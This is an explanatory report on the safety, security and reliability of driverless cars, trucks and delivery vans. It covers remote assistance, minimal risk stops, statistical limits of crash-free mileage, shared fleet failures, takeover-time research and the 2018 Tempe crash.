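# Driverless Cars, Trucks and Delivery Vehicles: Evidence on Safety, Security and Reliability Without a Human Driver

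## What a driver does, and what replaces the driver

A driverless vehicle is a car, truck or van that travels on public roads with no human inside able to take the controls, though it may carry passengers. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task while engaged, steers, accelerates and brakes. Most of the cars and vans are electric. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the business in the United States, added an all-electric van, the Ojai, to its Jaguar I-PACE cars in August 2026, as Garcia reported in *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles* (2026). For years companies tested such vehicles with a safety driver, a person on board who watches the system and takes over when it errs. Driverless vehicles operate without that person, and the dispute is over how often people get hurt, how well the vehicles withstand deliberate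 interference, and how dependably they keep working.

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now carry passengers in many cities in the United States and China and in a few elsewhere. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service reached 14 US cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Bloomberg estimated that more than 1,200 of its cars were in San Francisco (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). The Chinese company Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September (Pony AI, 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries by the end of July (虎嗅网, 2026, *小马智行*). Baidu's Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October, including driverless service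 in Shenzhen and Dubai (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Such fleet totals can include cars that still carry a safety driver. Driverless trucks are much rarer. Aurora, the American company furthest along, has fewer than 200 running and aims to reach that number by the end of 2026 (中财网, 2026, *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*). California issued its first permits to test automated trucks only in August, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). For deliveries, Chinese makers such as Neolix and Zelos have put thousands of small electric vans with no cab on city streets, and Pony AI has begun placing driverless light trucks with logistics customers.

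### The driver's jobs

Steering is the most visible part of a driver's job, but the driver also watches the road, keeps a distance from the car in front and guesses what a cyclist ahead is about to do. Drivers also detect faults, often without thinking about it, when they feel a flat tyre pull at the wheel, smell smoke or hear a load move behind the cab. US federal rules also require truck drivers to check the cargo and its fastenings within the first 50 miles of a trip, and again at intervals after that.

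When something breaks, the driver is the back-up. If the engine dies, the driver can still coast to the shoulder, pressing the brake and turning the wheel harder once power assistance is lost. Drivers also deal with other people. They stop at a green light when a police officer signals them to, and pull over for an ambulance. After a crash, they call for help, set out warning triangles and do what they can for the injured. A driver's presence also makes thieves less likely to target a trailer and taxi passengers less likely to start a fight.

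In a driverless vehicle, on-board equipment, remote staff and crews who travel to the vehicle share this work. The on-board equipment does the driving. It senses the surroundings with cameras, radar and usually lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, software turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, predicts where each will be over the next few seconds, picks a path and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

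Engineers design a driverless system for a particular set of places, roads, speeds, hours and weather, called its operational design domain. A service may cover one city's streets but not run on icy days. The evidence is limited to these conditions too. Waymo notes on its safety data page that neither its own crash figures nor the figures for human drivers it compares them with include snowy driving, because the cities they cover get no significant snowfall.

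Instruments take over the driver's job of detecting faults, but they don't catch everything. Tyre-pressure sensors and battery thermometers do at least as well as a human, and the computers test themselves. But an ordinary car has no sensor for the smell of burning, and a strap working loose on a trailer triggers no warning unless someone has fitted a sensor for it. Depot staff inspect the vehicles between trips, but a fault that develops after the inspection and has no sensor can go undetected until it changes how the vehicle moves.

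Makers replace the driver's muscle with backup systems: a second means of braking, a second steering motor, a separate power supply, and a computer whose only task is to stop the vehicle if the main one fails. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms to describe how much function remains after a fault. A fail-degraded system keeps operating safely below its normal performance, while a fail-safe system gives up its function and moves into a defined safe state. A person who drives a damaged car to the next garage at 20 miles an hour is providing a fail-degraded response. Designers of driverless vehicles rely heavily on fail-safe responses, which in practice means stopping.

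SAE International, the engineers' body whose document J3016 supplies most of the field's vocabulary, calls this stop a minimal risk condition. It defines the term as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system (ADS) brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition covers a car stopped in a live traffic lane as well as one in a lay-by, so whether a stop is safe depends on the traffic approaching from behind.

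*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for an automated vehicle to stop. Some arise while the vehicle is inside its operating conditions, such as a crash, a sensor fault, a software error, a lost radio link, flash ice, an object on the road or an occupant who turns violent. Others arise at the edge of those conditions, for instance when the sensors no longer give reliable information. The last group covers anything the designers never considered, including combinations of events that they had dismissed as too improbable. Kröger and Brettin drew up the list for privately owned cars, but very little in it depends on who owns the vehicle.

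Remote staff take over most of the driver's dealings with other people. Microphones can pick up a siren, and a remote worker can talk to a police officer or a frightened passenger through the car's loudspeaker. After a crash, the worker can call an ambulance, but nobody gives first aid unless a passer-by does. Locks, alarms and cameras replace the driver as a guard. They may deter a thief, and the cameras can record one, but they cannot physically stop a theft in progress.

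### One trip through a blocked lane

Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger along a two-way city street where a crew has closed the taxi's lane to repair a water pipe. From about 100 metres away, its lidar detects a row of small upright objects. Using colour from the cameras, the software labels them as traffic cones and identifies a parked truck and two people on foot behind them. It predicts that the truck will stay put and that the people may move, then searches for a path. On a wider street it would change lanes, but here the only gap is in the oncoming lane, and one of the workers is making a gesture that the software cannot confidently classify as "stop" or "come through". No available path satisfies its rules, so the car slows, stops a few metres short of the cones, switches on its hazard lights and sends a request for help with its camera views.

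At the assistance centre, a person looks at the pictures and sees the worker waving traffic past. She uses a mouse to draw a route around the cones. The ADS checks the route against its own sensor readings and drives it slowly. If a child runs out from behind the truck, the onboard software brakes without waiting for the centre, because it has been driving all along. The session ends once the vehicle passes the last cone. The passenger and everyone queuing behind lose a minute or two, depending on how many people staff the centre and how good the radio link is.

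She was providing remote assistance. In J3016, the term means that a distant human gives "information or advice" to a vehicle in driverless operation so that it can continue a trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, the distant human steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, often from a desk with a wheel and pedals. People commonly call both "remote control". If the connection drops during remote driving, the vehicle loses its driver, and something on board must take over within moments. This does not happen with remote assistance, because the vehicle's own driving system is still at work.

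Remote assistance also depends on the ADS that receives it. Brettin and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which a vehicle reaches a construction site, calls an operator, passes through with the operator's help and continues alone. The vehicle calls because the site lies outside the operating conditions of its ADS. If the link degrades while the vehicle is passing through, the operator can no longer guide it properly, and the ADS cannot be relied on to stop it well in conditions it was not designed for. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake at full force in front of a following car. They point out that J3016 does not directly address this case. They propose allowing remote help only where the vehicle can still carry out a suitable stopping manoeuvre by itself, if necessary with a separate system built for that purpose. The safety argument then does not depend on a perfect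 radio connection, which nobody can guarantee.

When a fault has stopped a fully automated vehicle, European Union rules allow it to leave the minimal risk condition only after its own self-checks, a human operator on board or at a distance, or both, have confirmed that the fault has gone. Kröger and Brettin compare the national versions of these rules. In Germany, the remote operator reviews manoeuvres that the ADS proposes and accepts one, or suggests another if the vehicle requests it. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot move off by itself, only a driver who is physically present may move the vehicle. They found no instructions in the rules for a vehicle whose fault persists. In practice, the operator sends a crew, who drive the vehicle away by hand if it still has controls and tow it if not. The crew's travel time is one of the disadvantages of having no driver, and on a motorway at night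 it can be the largest.

### Levels of automation, and the line that matters

J3016 also sorts vehicles into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, though the vehicle may give warnings or brake momentarily in an emergency. Level 1 automates either steering or speed. Level 2 automates both, but the human must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the system drives and the human may look away, but must take over on request. A Level 4 system drives the vehicle and handles its own failures, but only within its operating conditions. A Level 5 system would do the same anywhere a human could drive. The vehicles counted above as driverless are all Level 4.

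The level numbers describe how the maker has divided the work between human and machine, not how well the system drives. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" steers through city traffic, stops at lights and makes turns, but it is Level 2 because the owner must watch and correct it. A Level 4 truck keeps its level when it is tested with a safety driver, even though a human is supervising it. Anyone weighing evidence from a mile of driving therefore needs to know whether a person was there to intervene.

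Suppose a car's software would crash once every 10,000 miles on its own, and a human supervisor prevents 99 of every 100 of those crashes. Together they crash once every million miles. Without the supervisor, the same software crashes 100 times as often. A good record under supervision is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe on its own, unless the record also counts the supervisor's interventions and estimates what would have happened without each one. Unsupervised miles need no such correction, so Waymo bases its published comparison on "rider-only" miles, which are driven without a human driver. It had logged 220.6 million of them by the end of March 2026, including any miles on which remote staff helped the car.

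### Safety, security and reliability

Safety, for a road vehicle, means the absence of unreasonable risk of injury to anyone inside or outside it. Researchers mostly measure it in crashes or injuries per mile. Security is the ability to withstand deliberate interference, such as breaking into the software, jamming the radio link or standing in front of the vehicle. Reliability is the ability to keep working for a stated time under stated conditions, which for a passenger means reaching the destination. These concepts overlap, since a brake failure affects both safety and reliability, but they can also conflict.

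The clearest conflict between safety and reliability comes from caution. A fleet might meet 1,000 ambiguous objects a day, mostly plastic bags and shadows, of which one is a real danger. If the software stops for all 1,000, it will hit none of them but will block a lane 999 times for nothing. If it stops only for the 100 most suspicious, it will block far fewer lanes, but on some days it will hit the dangerous one. Better sensors and software reduce the problem by making fewer objects ambiguous. At any given level of skill, though, someone still has to choose the threshold for stopping, and a company that the public judges by its crashes has reason to set it cautiously.

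Crash statistics can miss the harm a driverless car causes by stopping in a live lane. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which is the strongest single figure in the driverless industry's favour. The comparison counts a crash only if the Waymo vehicle made contact, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that touched nothing. That is a fair way to match the two sets of data, but it excludes cases where a fire engine has to wait behind a stopped Waymo, or where another driver swerves around one and hits somebody else.

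Caution can also create security risks. A vehicle that stops whenever something stands in its way will stop for a robber, and anyone with a jammer can halt a vehicle that stops when it loses its radio link. Kröger and Brettin list malicious cyber attacks alongside fog banks and poor lane markings as reasons for a stop. The vehicle may respond the same way in each case, but an attacker can choose where and when it stops.

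## What can be worked out by reasoning alone

Some consequences of removing the driver follow from arithmetic and definitions, without crash data. We can calculate how far a fleet must drive before a crash-free record is meaningful evidence of safety, and what happens when a thousand vehicles share a fault. We can also question whether a stopped vehicle is safe, and whether automation relieves people of the hard work.

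### How many miles a clean record needs

A fleet that drives n miles without a death may still have a true death rate above zero, because even a fleet with a poor rate can be lucky. If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which for a small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce no deaths in n miles less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

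Kalra and Paddock made the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known at the time, would need 12.5 years to do this, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

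The current figure is almost the same, at about 272 million miles. This is 2.996 divided by the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). For the first half of 2026, the agency reported a rate of 1.02 in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. The full-year rate is the better one to use because the second half of a year is usually deadlier.

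The number of miles a fleet needs depends on which human drivers it is compared with. NHTSA estimates 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico, so a fleet would need 637 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than drivers in Rhode Island, and 188 million for New Mexico. The national rate also changes over time, and was 1.38 in 2021. If nobody had died in Waymo's 220.6 million driverless miles up to the end of March 2026, that record would have been enough to show a death rate below the human rate of 2021, but not below that of 2025.

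Zero deaths is also the easiest case. Once a fleet has had some, its death rate has to be estimated, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that getting within 20% of the true rate takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement at the 95% confidence level, and a fleet only 5% safer would need 215 billion. Their formula gives roughly 1.1 billion for a fleet that halves the death rate, but only about six deaths would be expected over that distance, and the approximation behind the formula is crude with so few. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same test for a fleet 20% safer takes 161 million miles when applied to reported injuries. This is one reason measured comparisons with human drivers rely on injury crashes.

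Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not settle the question of deaths. Fleets have grown a great deal since then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance paper, gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the company added about 50 million in the following quarter. At that pace it would have passed 272 million around the beginning of July 2026, while 11 billion would take more than 50 years. Waymo drove those miles on public streets with nobody at the wheel, so the evidence came after release, as Kalra and Paddock expected.

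The rule also assumes that r stays the same, but driverless vehicles get new software, which may change it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* sorts Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 into three software versions, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. Treating each version as a new driver would leave about 39 million miles for each, if the miles were evenly divided. Even with no deaths, that would be too few miles to rule out a death rate seven times the human one. Treating each version separately is probably too strict, since many updates change little, but anyone who pools the miles assumes that no update made the driving worse.

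Developers work around the problem by releasing vehicles in stages, starting with a few and adding more as they accumulate miles without incident. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping", consider it inevitable, and offer a statistical method for limiting the risk along the way. The rule of three can be used to estimate how large that risk could be. After 10 million miles without a death, the upper bound is 3 deaths per 10 million miles, so the next million miles should cause at most 0.3 deaths on average. That bound is still 27 times the human rate, so a regulator needs evidence besides the mileage to accept the next stage, such as results from simulation, track tests or an analysis of the design.

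### Failures that arrive together

A rate per mile is an average, so it doesn't show how failures are spread over time. Two fleets of 1,000 vehicles can both average one breakdown a day but fail in very different ways. In the first, each vehicle breaks down independently, with a probability of 0.001 a day. In the second, a single fault stops every vehicle on one day in 1,000, and nothing goes wrong on the other 999.

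| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakdowns per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no breakdown | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more | about one in 9 million | one in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 32 |

Three recovery crews could handle the first fleet's breakdowns indefinitely. If each recovery takes an hour, the same crews would need two weeks of round-the-clock work to clear the second fleet after many of its vehicles fail on the same day. Smaller failures of this kind have happened in real fleets. More than 100 Baidu robotaxis halted together in Wuhan, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). After a power cut stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco, the safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once.

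Most fleets will fall between these two cases. Suppose nine in ten of a vehicle's breakdowns affect it alone and one in ten comes from a fault that stops the whole fleet. The fleet still averages one breakdown a day, and a total stoppage happens once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Better tyres and motors will not make total stoppages rarer. Icy mornings can also cause trouble for many human drivers at once, but a software update can reach every vehicle in a driverless fleet overnight.

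Shared faults are also easy to miss in the data. The second fleet has a 69% chance of getting through its first year without a breakdown. If it does, an analyst who applied the rule of three to 365,000 separate vehicle-days would put the daily probability of failure below 0.0000082, which is about 120 times too low. Because the vehicles all fail or all work on a given day, the sample is really 365 days, and the correct upper bound is 3/365, or 0.8% a day.

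The same arithmetic applies inside one vehicle. If a main brake and a back-up each fail independently on one trip in 10,000, both fail on one trip in 100 million. If 1% of each brake's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flooded connector, both fail on about one trip in a million, 100 times as often. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that engineers must model such dependencies explicitly. Keeping the hardware and software of main and back-up systems separate can often deal with faults they would otherwise share. Shared weaknesses in perception are harder to deal with, because using different types of sensor reduces them but does not eliminate them. Fog, for example, degrades both cameras and lidar.

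Kröger and Brettin point to the nuclear industry, which learned that adding more identical safety equipment does not make failure extremely unlikely. Plants also need different designs of the same equipment, such as their emergency diesel generators. A driverless fleet could copy this by running two independently written driving systems, each on half the vehicles, so that a bug in one would stop half the fleet instead of all of it. But each system would then build up its record of failure-free miles half as fast as a single system running the whole fleet.

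### When standing still is the safer choice

A vehicle that has stopped in a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, because "minimal" means only the least risk available at the time. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish the term from "safe state", which they use only for a state without unreasonable risk. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) identify the underlying assumption that less motion means less risk. This holds only if braking, standing still and leaving again are together less dangerous than driving on, for everyone affected, not only the people in the car.

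This usually does hold on a quiet street, where traffic is slow, drivers expect to meet parked and stopped vehicles, and someone who reacts late at 25 miles an hour can still stop within about 25 metres. Kröger and Brettin still want the remote operator to move the car out of the lane if it can move safely, but once it is at the side there is time to arrange a recovery. Braking can be riskier than being stopped, and a car that brakes without checking its surroundings will stop in a good place only by chance. In an earlier simulation, several members of Brettin's team examined a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the strategy unsafe.

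In a motorway lane, by contrast, staying put can be the more dangerous choice. A following driver travelling at 65 miles an hour needs about 100 metres to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,500 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 fails to notice the stopped car in time. Over half an hour, 750 vehicles would arrive and the chance of a collision would be about 7%. Moving slowly to the hard shoulder is then the better choice unless the move itself is more likely to cause an equally bad crash. If a crew could clear the lane in two minutes, the risk of staying put would drop to 0.5%, and moving a damaged car might well be more dangerous.

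Kröger and Brettin list what can go wrong with such a move. The link to the operator may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who expect the car to stay still may be confused when it moves. Their ranking of the options by risk is illustrative and includes no measured values. The hard shoulder usually ranks as the least risky, but a car there may have trouble leaving because it has to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. An operator may therefore reasonably leave it there even after the fault has cleared.

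A driverless car that stops near a fire may be in little danger itself, but it can endanger people waiting for the fire engine behind it. Tandon and colleagues observe that the idea of a minimal risk condition rests on the assumption that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle, which a fire engine in a narrow street cannot do. In one of their examples, a driverless car in Austin stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand. They collected such cases from news reports and public hearings because something had gone wrong, so the list cannot show how often stopping causes trouble. NHTSA considered the problem widespread enough to write to developers on 8 July 2026, and Axios interpreted the letter as aimed mainly at Waymo (*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026). The agency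 had documented driverless vehicles blocking ambulances and firefighters, and others driving into active emergency scenes (*Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*).

Those last cases are why "keep moving" is no better as a general rule. The firefighter may want the car to reverse 20 metres, which it can do only if its software recognises the firefighter and understands the gesture. A designer could fairly answer that when software cannot interpret a scene, every movement is a guess, and a wrong guess among people on foot could kill someone. That justifies stopping as a last resort, but it does not justify a company's vehicles needing that last resort at scenes that most human drivers can handle.

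A stopped vehicle must also get moving again. Kröger and Brettin cite a 2021 paper by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who judge a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles end up in it, how dangerous the position is, and how quickly someone resolves it. The third gets the least attention. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement whenever a vehicle resumes its trip, but does not specify what the human should do. To see what that involves, Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight specialists and traced five causes of a stop through a series of yes-or-no questions. Many paths ended with the vehicle returning to traffic temporarily to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. Kröger and Brettin add that an operator may sometimes have only two options, both unacceptable.

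Their remedy is to keep the vehicle off any stretch of road where stopping would leave it in unacceptable danger, however well it normally handles that road. Applied strictly, this would rule out some motorway sections with no shoulder. A fault shared by many vehicles makes the requirement harder to meet, because a shoulder with room for one stopped car may not have room for ten.

### What automation leaves for people to do

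Driverless vehicles that stop and need a human's help have a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She wrote that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers' own mistakes then become a major source of trouble, and the operator still has to handle whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which is mostly the difficult cases.

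Operators' skills also fade without use. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may be a novice again when it fails. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Operators in manually run plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency. People also struggle to keep watching a screen on which little happens. Their attention fades within about half an hour, a limit that researchers have since tested on drivers. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

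A safety driver fits this description closely. Removing the driver solves part of the problem, because nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving and then grab the wheel within a second or two. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop at the roadside. But bored safety drivers did sometimes catch errors that the software had missed. Under remote assistance, the vehicle requests help when its software detects a problem, so nobody may be watching when the software makes an error it does not detect.

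Removing the driver can also give the people who step in more practice. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives a total of 100,000 miles a day, and each car needs help once every 1,000 miles. Twenty remote workers would each handle five requests a day, while the owner of a single such car, driving 12,000 miles a year, would face one a month. Pooling requests gives workers much less practice with rare emergencies. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles would occur every 100 days across the fleet, and any one worker would handle it about once every five and a half years. Bainbridge's argument applies fully to these emergencies, and better software makes the problem worse by reducing the number of ordinary requests. Simulators help, but as she pointed out, no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies.

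Kröger and Brettin note that a remote operator also depends mainly on the vehicle's own sensors for information about a stopped car. If a dirty or misaligned camera caused the stop, the operator may be looking at the street through the same camera, so the same fault would hinder both the car and the operator. Some of the work that automation leaves to people also goes to those with no training in it, like the first responders in Austin who had to move the car. Every vehicle running the same software now also shares the designers' mistakes that Bainbridge put first.

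### What still has to be measured

Several of these conclusions reverse when the rates change, and the actual rates cannot be worked out by reasoning alone. Staying in the motorway lane is the wrong choice if recovery takes half an hour, but may be the right one if it takes two minutes. A shared fault may be tolerable once in 27 years but not once every three years. Crash reports, fleet records and experiments on people are needed to establish how long recovery crews take, how many people driverless vehicles injure per mile, and how often a remote worker misreads a scene.

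## Experiments on people who supervise or rescue a vehicle

Most experiments on people in automated cars measure how quickly someone can take back the controls. A volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads, watches a film or plays a game while the car steers itself along a motorway. After some minutes, an alarm sounds because there is something ahead that the system cannot handle, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane. The takeover time runs from the alarm to the volunteer's first deliberate input, which researchers commonly define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time budget runs from the alarm to the moment the car would reach the obstacle.

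### Taking back the wheel

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people given that much time tend to use it. In experiments that compared long and short time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. The 2.72-second average therefore reflects how much time the experimenters allowed as well as how fast people can take over.

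Distraction delays drivers most when it occupies their hands. Holding a phone or tablet added a delay of 1.33 seconds, while looking at something that didn't need to be held added only 0.29 seconds. Talking seems to cause little delay. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which a phone conversation slowed young drivers by about 0.2 seconds in light traffic. Heavy traffic slowed them by 0.9 seconds even without a conversation.

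Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgency could explain this pattern if emergencies make people both quicker and rougher, but the evidence conflicts. Sekadakis and Yannis found that urgent requests went with longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. The two analyses also differ on whether traffic slows people down. Liang and colleagues point out that researchers use the same terms for different intervals, and that the conditions affecting takeover time are hard to separate. The pooled average takeover time is probably more reliable than any claim about what affects it.

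Drivers need more time to finish taking over than to start. Liang and colleagues compared measured takeover times with the time budgets that experimenters recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first input, and the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds to finish the manoeuvre. A car at 120 km/h covers nearly 290 metres in the combined time, so the system would have to detect its own limits from that far away to warn the driver in time, which it cannot do for a failure it does not predict.

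Average response times also don't show how long the slowest people take, and those people matter most for safety. In heavy traffic, Körber's young drivers averaged 3.52 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.17. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, about 1% would have needed more than 7 seconds, a widely used time budget. Those drivers would reach the obstacle before they had done anything. Few experiments could detect this, because a typical one has about 20 participants. Even if all 20 avoid the obstacle, the true share of drivers who would hit it could be almost 14%, by the same reasoning that produces the rule of three.

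Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car rather than a simulator. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers on real roads reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in the experiments. Drivers in the manufacturers' tests were probably already watching the road, which may explain the difference.

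For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. For 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the handover, they measured time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

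This means that the danger often peaks after the human has taken charge. It does not prove that handing over made things worse, because drivers tend to step in just as a gap is closing, and braking takes time to work. The clips also leave out every case in which a driver should have taken over but did not.

### Attention on a long, quiet drive

A safety driver has a harder task than most volunteers in takeover experiments, because the car may not sound an alarm when the driver needs to take over. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports an experiment in which volunteers watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply as the drive went on, and their reactions slowed. In a similar 40-minute experiment with 60 drivers at Rice University and Texas Tech University, accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, according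 to the engineering news site Electronics360.

Supervising an automated car can also make people drowsy. *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises a simulator study in which well-rested people in an automated car reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes, while those who drove themselves showed almost no signs of fatigue in an hour. Among people short of sleep, half of those in the automated car were moderately tired after 20 minutes, a level the manual drivers took 45 to 50 minutes to reach.

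Ordinary drivers also lose attention, so people supervising an automated car should be compared with them rather than with a perfect observer. Automation seems to make the problem worse. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used electrical responses in the brain to measure how much attention people had to spare. Attention dropped early when the car drove itself, but it also declined later in the drive whatever the level of automation. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) report a larger decline under automation.

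Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, attribute it to having too little to do. Yet the volunteers in the 2018 experiment rated their 40 minutes of watching as demanding and stressful. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. They found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving, but people looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving when the system was on. A company could give its safety drivers more to do if boredom is the cause, but if watching is exhausting, extra tasks might make matters worse and the company should shorten their shifts instead.

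None of these findings comes from a full working day. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) also found that the tasks used in driving research overlap little with the classic laboratory tests of vigilance, and differ greatly between the simulator and the road. The size of the decline in a real test vehicle is therefore uncertain. There is an unusually detailed record of one case, a crash in 2018.

### The crash in Tempe

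On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, was in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

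| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The SUV leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now normally have her in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the SUV in time |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking |
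| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The SUV hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the SUV's path. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

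That left the operator to prevent the crash. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.25 seconds for highly urgent takeovers, so an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force, with little time to spare.

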